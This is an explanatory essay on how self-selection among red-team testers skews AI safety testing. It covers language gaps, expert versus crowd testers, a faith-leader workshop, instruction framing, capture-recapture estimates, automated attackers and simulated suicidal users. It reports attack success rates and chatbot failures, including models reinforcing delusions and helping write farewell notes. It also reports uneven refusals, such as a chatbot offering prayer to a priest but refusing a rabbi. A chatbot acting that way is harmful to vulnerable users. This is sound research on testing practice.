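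Language also limits who can find a failure. According to *Anecdoctoring* (2025), red teaming is disproportionately done in English, which contributes to differences in safety between languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) adds that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. AI judges don't fully solve the problem, because they are less reliable in languages they handle poorly. A company that hires only English speakers will have this blind spot even if its testers are willing to read violent material.

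Switching languages doesn't always reveal more failures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks in four languages, using software to plan and write the attacks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% for harmful assistance in English, 47.1% in French, 47.9% in Hindi and 44.5% in Telugu. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% in English and between 68.7% and 71.2% in the other languages. Because software wrote the attacks, these figures separate the effect of a language from the effect of the people who speak it. They suggest that testing only in English would have given roughly the right result for these two models on this kind of task. They don't show whether a Telugu speaker would notice an insult that other testers would miss.

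### Experts and amateurs

Experts seem likely to find failures that amateurs miss, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites earlier research in which medical professionals spotted clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. But experts often work under better conditions too. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts usually had fewer limits on their time, and some received versions of the model without its safeguards. In two of the exercises, testing reportedly lasted six or seven months.

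If an expert with six months finds something that a crowdworker missed in half an hour, the difference could be due to expertise, time or access. An organiser could separate these by giving a crowd as much time and freedom as the experts get, but Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that had tried this. An internal team may also notice a failure but play it down or leave it unreported. Feffer and colleagues argue that employees might never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

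One recent comparison suggests that expertise mainly helps testers exploit known weaknesses more fully rather than find new ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared attacks designed with expert guidance with attacks that a computer assembled at random. The expert-guided attacks succeeded more often against every model that was vulnerable at all. But both approaches were strongest in almost the same places across five kinds of harm and the two most vulnerable models, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

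This result is based on only ten combinations of model and harm, and the categories were broad. An expert might find a new biological danger without changing how biology ranks against the other categories. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a pool of testers without experts will overlook whole areas of risk. Such a pool may instead find the weak areas but underestimate how bad they are.

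### Eleven faith leaders

Many people turn to a priest, rabbi or imam in a crisis, and some now ask a chatbot instead. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, invited 11 faith leaders from the Seattle area to spend a day at Microsoft Research testing ChatGPT running GPT-5. Four were Christian, four Jewish and three Muslim, and eight were men. They received meals but no pay, partly because many faith leaders can't accept payment. They worked alone and in mixed groups, and tried 738 prompts covering 126 scenarios.

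The faith leaders thought the chatbot did better than they had expected, but they also found problems. It offered prayer to a priest but refused a rabbi in the same group. It often accepted invented scripture as genuine. It also kept conversations going without suggesting that the user speak to a local faith leader, which participants feared could leave someone in crisis more isolated.

Lutz and Weyl then wrote 671 prompts based on the workshop and ran them on GPT-4o, an older model, because their testing software didn't support GPT-5. Microsoft's standard safety software checked the answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and flagged only 89 of them (13%). When a message suggested religious psychosis, in which a person might believe they are a prophet, the software gave the answer the lowest possible score. Lutz and Weyl also scored the answers with their own measures,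 based on the faith leaders' concerns. Only 22.7% of answers directed the user to human help, and 46.9% acknowledged the user's faith.

These results show that the standard software missed problems the faith leaders cared about, but not that other testers would have missed them. Software that checks for four kinds of harmful content won't flag an answer for failing to mention a doctor, whoever wrote the prompt. A psychiatric nurse might have recognised the signs of psychosis just as quickly, and companies already invite mental health professionals to test their models. But noticing that an answer misdescribed a Christian doctrine, as one participant did, seems to require a tester who knows theology.

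Some failures were probably missed because testing didn't cover the relevant topics. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) describes a fixed set of tests for Christian guidance that found 25 cases in which a model failed to direct someone to urgent help. Anyone can run these tests once they exist, whatever their religious beliefs, but someone first has to think of including the topic. People who counsel the bereaved every week may be more likely to do so than a security engineer.

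The workshop also had some self-selection. Everyone who came had used a chatbot before, and Lutz and Weyl acknowledge that they didn't hear from people who refuse to use one. Those people might have judged the same answers more harshly. Some participants also struggled at first to think of malicious prompts. People who recognise harm well may not be as good at imagining how to cause it, so replacing ordinary red teamers with faith leaders could create new blind spots.

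### When the instructions or the scoring explain the difference

Instructions can change the results of a test even when the tester stays the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describes an experiment in which researchers used one AI model to attack five others. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 study, into 45 versions and ran 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when the instructions defined the harm.

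The attacker was software with the same settings throughout, so neither skill nor squeamishness can explain these differences. People might react to instructions differently than software does, and the experiment focused on how often attacks succeeded rather than on whether they revealed new kinds of failure. But the result means that researchers can't simply credit differences between Anthropic's crowdworkers and STAR's testers to the people, because Anthropic gave its workers an open-ended task and no definition of harm, while STAR's testers had a specific rule to break.

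Scoring can also create a false difference. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to identical outputs from two models. The success rate depended on the method and on where the researchers drew the line between harmful and harmless. In one comparison, the choice changed which model looked safer. The experiments covered only English prompts from one dataset, but the problem is probably common. The paper also reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found that researchers often borrow a definition of success without stating it. If two groups of testers judge their own attacks, as Anthropic's workers did, the stricter group will report fewer failures even if both groups saw the same answers.

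### What would single out self-selection

To show that self-selection caused a blind spot, researchers would need to compare people who accept extreme content with people who decline it. Both groups would have to test the same model with the same instructions, time, access and pay. The people scoring the results shouldn't know which group a tester belonged to. None of the studies described above did this. STAR came closest because its attackers worked under similar conditions, but it compared members of a demographic group with outsiders, not people who accept extreme content with people who decline it.

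People who decline extreme content can't ethically be made to test it. But researchers could ask everyone in advance which topics they would accept, then give both the willing and the unwilling a milder topic that nobody had refused. Suppose that 2% of the willing people and 10% of the unwilling people would find a certain failure. A study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is about 280 people in total, not many more than the 225 attackers in STAR. Whether or not the study found a difference, the result might not carry over to violent material.

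Another design would use the extreme content itself. Researchers could randomly offer some people $30 an hour to test violent content and others $60, then pay everyone who accepted $60. Both groups would do the same work for the same money, but the group with the higher offer should include more people who had been reluctant. If that group found failures that an equally large group with the lower offer missed, the difference would probably be due to who had agreed to take part.

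This design would need many more people, because most of those who accept $60 would also have accepted $30. If 20% of people accept the lower offer and 30% accept the higher one, the extra money persuaded only about a third of those who accept the higher one. With the same invented chances of finding the failure, the study would need about 700 testers in each group rather than 140. It still wouldn't measure people who refuse the work at any price, who may differ most from the testers.

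## What can reduce the skew or make up for it?

Organisers have to let people refuse to test extreme content. Requiring everyone to do it would end self-selection, but forcing harmful work on people would be wrong, and unwilling testers might make little effort. Organisers can instead try to get more kinds of people to accept, or adjust the results to account for those who refuse.

### Learning from refusals

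An organiser can start with a neutral invitation, for example to "paid testing of AI models", give everyone who replies a short questionnaire, and then describe the content fully before anyone agrees to see it. People who dislike violent material may still reply to such an invitation, so the organiser can later compare those who accepted with those who declined after reading the description. Carnahan and McFarland's prison advertisement, by contrast, put people off before the researchers had learned anything about them.

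The final pool may be almost as skewed as before, because someone who would have ignored an advertisement for violent work will probably decline after reading the description. The main benefit is that the organiser learns who declined. Some people may also stay because the tasks are milder than a lurid advertisement would have suggested.

The task description needs to be specific. Qian and colleagues held separate hour-long sessions with 15 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms. The workers valued clear, specific warnings, while task designers worried that detail would put people off. Detail probably would put people off, but after a vague warning those people would just refuse later, once they saw the content.

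In the same sessions, the researchers showed workers several ways to refuse, including a single choice covering all "sensitive tasks" and a set of filters for particular kinds of content, such as cyberbullying. Given a single choice, someone who can read about murder but not about sexual abuse may refuse both, but with filters they could refuse only sexual abuse. Filters are an easy improvement, but the sessions collected opinions about designs, so they can't show how many more people would stay.

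Organisers can also ask people who decline whether the reason was the content, the pay or the time, and which topics they would accept. Amazon has no such answers from the people who never registered for its uplift study. Many people who decline will ignore a survey too, so it helps to ask the main questions before describing the content.

A questionnaire answered before the first day can also show whether testers arrived tolerant or became so. Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess their content moderators before they started the job, so they can't rule out that the moderators already differed from other workers. But people who want the job may try to look tough, so the organiser should promise not to use the answers for selection, and keep that promise.

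Comparing recruits from different places is another way to look for self-selection. Psychologists who run studies online sometimes put a different link in each place they advertise, so they can tell where each reply came from. They then compare the groups' results and dropout rates. An AI company could do this with a hacking forum, a nurses' association and a crowdwork site. If the nurses reported failures that the hackers missed, the company would know that its usual channel wasn't enough. If the groups agreed, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the most sensitive people in all three could have decided not to take part after reading the description.

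### Sharing out the work

Testers can list every topic they are willing to work on, and a computer can pick from each list at random. This stops testers from drifting towards easy topics, and it takes the decision away from managers. Ren and colleagues report that red teaming is often done by students, recent graduates and women, who have little authority in their organisations. They may find it hard to object when a manager assigns them pornography.

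Random assignment also makes topics easier to compare. If people willing to test both fraud and violence are randomly assigned to one or the other, a difference in results is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of testers. The comparison still leaves out people willing to test only fraud.

A quota sets a minimum number of attempts for a topic that testers neglect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* supports this approach. It argues that which risks an exercise covers is a design decision, and that the exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't asked to look for. In its simulated attacks, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model did (about 1.31).

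Quotas work only for topics that someone has thought of, and the organiser has to check that the attempts are serious. Quotas can also concentrate the work among a few people. If only six people accept a topic with a quota of 600 attempts, each has to make 100, and the result depends on six people's ideas.

Graded exposure means starting testers on mild material and letting them move on to harsher material if they wish, perhaps from text to images. People then know more about what they are agreeing to, and someone who stops halfway has still contributed. But only the most tolerant people reach the worst material, so the pool testing it is the most skewed. Organisers should record where each person stopped. Graded exposure seems sensible, but there is little evidence that it keeps a wider range of people in red teaming.

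Better support might also persuade more people to stay. Gauthier and colleagues suggest giving red teamers the protections they propose for content moderators. They attribute the risk to repeated exposure combined with pressure from the organisation and inadequate support. An employer can reduce the pressure and improve the support while still testing the same topic. It is uncertain whether this would make the pool less skewed. Many of the students who tested image generators in Punjab used the counselling on offer, but nobody knows how many would have left without it.

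### Weighting the testers who took part

Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. An AI company could do the same with ratings of how severe an output is.

In an invented example, 80 men and 20 women rate a violent output, and the target population is half male and half female. The men's average is 4 out of 7 and the women's is 5, so the plain average is 4.2. Weighting each woman's rating by 2.5 and each man's by 0.625 matches the population and raises the average to 4.5.

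Weighting reduces precision even when it works. The 20 women's ratings now make up half of the weighted average, so it is only about as precise as an average from 64 equally weighted raters.

More importantly, weighting corrects only for traits the company has measured. Suppose that tolerant people of both sexes were more likely to accept the work, and that if everyone had taken part, the averages would have been 4.5 for men and 5.5 for women. The true average is then 5, and weighting by gender has removed less than half of the error. To weight by tolerance, the company would need to have measured it and to know how it varies in the population.

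Weighting also fails when a group has no members in the pool, because there are no answers to weight. If 5% of users are in crisis but only one of 100 raters is, that rater's answers count five times and represent all users in crisis.

### Estimating the total from two pools

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then fishing again. If 40% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture, and it can be applied to two pools of testers instead of two catches.

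Suppose one pool finds 40 kinds of failure and another, working separately, finds 30. Twelve kinds appear on both lists. The first pool therefore found 12 of the second pool's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the failures, 40 is 40% of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the pools have found 58 kinds (40 + 30, minus the 12 found by both), so an estimated 42 or so remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the pools share so few failures. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 97 kinds, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129.

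*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts the method to incomplete records of what AI agents did, and sets out six conditions for using it. It cites earlier uses in software inspections and in security audits that language models carried out on web applications. To use the method for red teaming, organisers would also have to decide when two testers have found the same kind of failure. If they split failures into narrower kinds, the testers' lists will overlap less and the estimate will rise.

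The calculation assumes that one pool is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other found it. Self-selection can break that assumption. Suppose the 100 failures all concern topics that both pools accepted, and 60 more concern sexual content, which both declined. The pools would still find 40 and 30 failures, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 160.

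Partial avoidance causes a smaller error of the same kind. If each pool finds three of the 60 sexual failures, with none in common, the lists grow to 43 and 33 while the overlap stays at 12. The estimate rises to 118, which is still 42 too low. In general, the estimate is too low when the same failures are hard for both pools, because the easy ones make up too much of the overlap. It is also too low if the pools swap tips, because that makes their lists more alike.

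The estimate can also be too high if the pools differ too much. If one pool avoided violence and the other avoided sex, they might share only four failures, and the formula would give 300. Using two pools with opposite tastes therefore helps testers find failures but makes the estimate of the total less reliable. With three or more pools, statisticians can model some of the dependence between the lists. They still can't estimate the number of failures on a topic that every pool refused without making an assumption about it.

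### What automated attackers inherit

In automated red teaming, one AI model attacks another, often by rewriting a set of starting prompts ("seeds") thousands of times. The attacking model can't be traumatised, so far fewer people need to handle the worst material, and it can make far more attempts than a human team. This is the most promising way to cover topics that human testers decline to work on, but people still influence how the test is done.

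Automated attacks can reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the seed prompts. If volunteers wrote hundreds of prompts about hate speech and none about suicide, a program that rewrites those prompts will produce many more about hate speech. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Its researchers tried to fix this by using a model to generate goals for the attacker and by rewarding attacks that differed from earlier ones. This reduces the dependence on human examples, but someone still has to decide what counts as harmful or different.

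*PersonaTeaming* (2026) criticises automated methods for focusing on predefined risks and attack styles without considering who the attacker is. The project gives the attacking model a persona, a short description of the kind of person who might write the prompt. In earlier experiments, *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that personas increased the share of successful attacks and usually kept the attacks at least as varied. Personas of ordinary users could produce more varied prompts than personas of red teamers.

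The later version also lets people write the personas themselves. A bereavement counsellor who would never agree to read hundreds of replies about suicide could describe the people who come for help, and software would then hold the conversations. This would recover some of the knowledge that opt-in testing loses. But a written description leaves out much of what the counsellor would notice in a real exchange.

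The attacking model may refuse too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that its attacking model's step-by-step reasoning had to be turned off because the model refused to write attacks with it on. Developers train models to avoid many of the same topics that people find disturbing, so the attacking model could refuse on topics that already have few human testers. An organiser who used capture-recapture on a human pool and an automated one would then underestimate the total. The model's refusals are at least recorded, so organisers can count them by topic.

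Finally, most automated tests use another model to grade the results, and researchers check its grades against those of human experts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that the automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That is decent agreement, but if the experts were all unusually tolerant, a judge that matched them would be too tolerant as well. Using the majority view also hides cases where one expert saw a harm that the others missed.

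Experts may not offer a firm standard. They rarely agree on which mental-health replies are safe, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). So replacing one set of graders with another could change the result even if neither set was obviously biased.

### Transluce's simulated users

Simulation is most useful for tests that would otherwise need vulnerable users, since asking suicidal people to test a chatbot would be dangerous. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the largest independent test of this kind, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

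Transluce created 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult, and ran them against 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the chatbots on 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define and check. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are less clear-cut and were identified by Transluce during the work.

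The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support much more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a chatbot treated the user's situation as a task. Some models would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested it was about the user's own death, and a few helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model might also urge someone to seek support while still supplying the material they had asked for. A tester who looked only for a crisis hotline would have passed such a reply.

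Simulated users have a clear advantage over volunteers here because they can't decline a topic or drop out. Transluce could also test every model with the same 157 users. With human volunteers, an apparent improvement between two models might have come from a change in who was testing.

The simulated users are still limited by the information used to create them. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make the simulations more realistic. This bases the test on people who really use chatbots rather than on what red teamers imagine. But those people had chosen to confide in ChatGPT or Claude, so the data leave out anyone who avoids chatbots or hides their distress from them.

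The number of conversations can also make the sample look more varied than it is. Each pairing of a simulated user with a model version has about four conversations on average. Running each pairing another hundred times would measure the models' behaviour towards these 157 users more precisely, but it wouldn't add any users. And because Transluce deliberately made many of the users difficult, the percentages don't estimate how often real people in crisis encounter these failures.

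Transluce has released the transcripts, the descriptions of the simulated users and the scoring rules. Other researchers can therefore have a different group grade the same conversations to check, with little extra work, whether the judges overlooked something. The new graders would have to read conversations about suicide, so they too would choose whether to take part.

### Comparing people with machines

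Human and automated red teaming are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people in open contests range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so their average success rate may make people look worse than they are. Software may also make orders of magnitude more attempts, and each one takes much less effort.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones more directly, though on ordinary customer-service tasks. In the study, 451 people worked through 165 tasks with AI agents, and 31 models did the same while playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too alike in style, and seldom realistically frustrated or unclear, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. If simulated users in a safety test also state their troubles too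 clearly, a chatbot may look better at noticing distress than it is.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 user simulators of many kinds on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real people. Combining simulators that behaved differently produced a mix closer to real users than either simulator alone. Drawing simulated testers from different sources may help for the same reason it helps with human testers.

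*AutoSim* (October 2026) compared simulated users with people using a conversational search system. The simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, while the real users averaged 12.8. A separate program told the two apart with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Telling the model to be brief, or showing it real messages, changed the surface statistics but didn't bring the score below 0.85. The gap closed and a bias in the test results disappeared only after the researchers retrained the model. A company therefore can't assume that a better-written persona will make a simulated user realistic.

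None of these comparisons involved extreme content, where real conversations are private and real users may be in danger. People who can play such users well offer a partial check on simulated users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots for the company Mpathic, using scenarios written by clinicians. It also notes that leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice. If psychologists and simulated users tested the same chatbots, and the same judges scored both sets of conversations, researchers could see which failures only one group provoked. The psychologists would also have chosen to do the work, but they might not share the software's blind spots.

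### What a composition report would contain

Readers can't judge how skewed a pool is unless the organiser reports who was in it. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, criticised the lack of industry standards for red teaming and the difficulty of comparing results. Several groups have since proposed what evaluators should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends disclosing the methods, the exact system tested and the sources of error, but would let evaluators withhold details that could help someone misuse a model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends publishing the instructions too, or at least describing them. Transluce followed a disclosure standard called AEF-1 and published a template of its agreements with the AI companies.

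Any of these could easily include a report on the makeup of the tester pool, built around a small table. The figures here are invented, and everyone who left did so after accepting.

| Topic | Invited | Accepted | Declined | Didn't reply | Left early | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 400 | 240 | 40 | 120 | 12 | 228 |
| Violence | 400 | 160 | 120 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
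| Sexual content | 400 | 100 | 180 | 120 | 50 | 50 |

Without the table, a company could truthfully say that 240 people had tested its model, and few readers would guess that only 50 of them had finished the work on sexual content.

The counts can also be used to work out how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose half of those who finished each topic judged a certain output to be severe. For sexual content, that is 25 of the 400 people invited. The share among everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the other 350 would have agreed, and about 94% if all of them would have. For fraud, the same calculation gives a range of 28.5% to 71.5%. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the wider range for sexual content means that we can conclude much less from that test.

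The report should add how the organiser advertised, what the invitation said about the content, how much it paid, and how many serious attempts each topic received. It should also say why people declined or left, and whether their answers to the first questionnaire differed from those of the people who stayed. For automated tests, it should say where the seed prompts came from, how often the attacking model refused each topic, and who checked the judge. If a group is so small that readers could identify its members, the organiser can merge it with another.

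A topic that everyone declined should stay in the table with a zero beside it. If the organiser drops the row, readers can't tell that nobody tested the topic.
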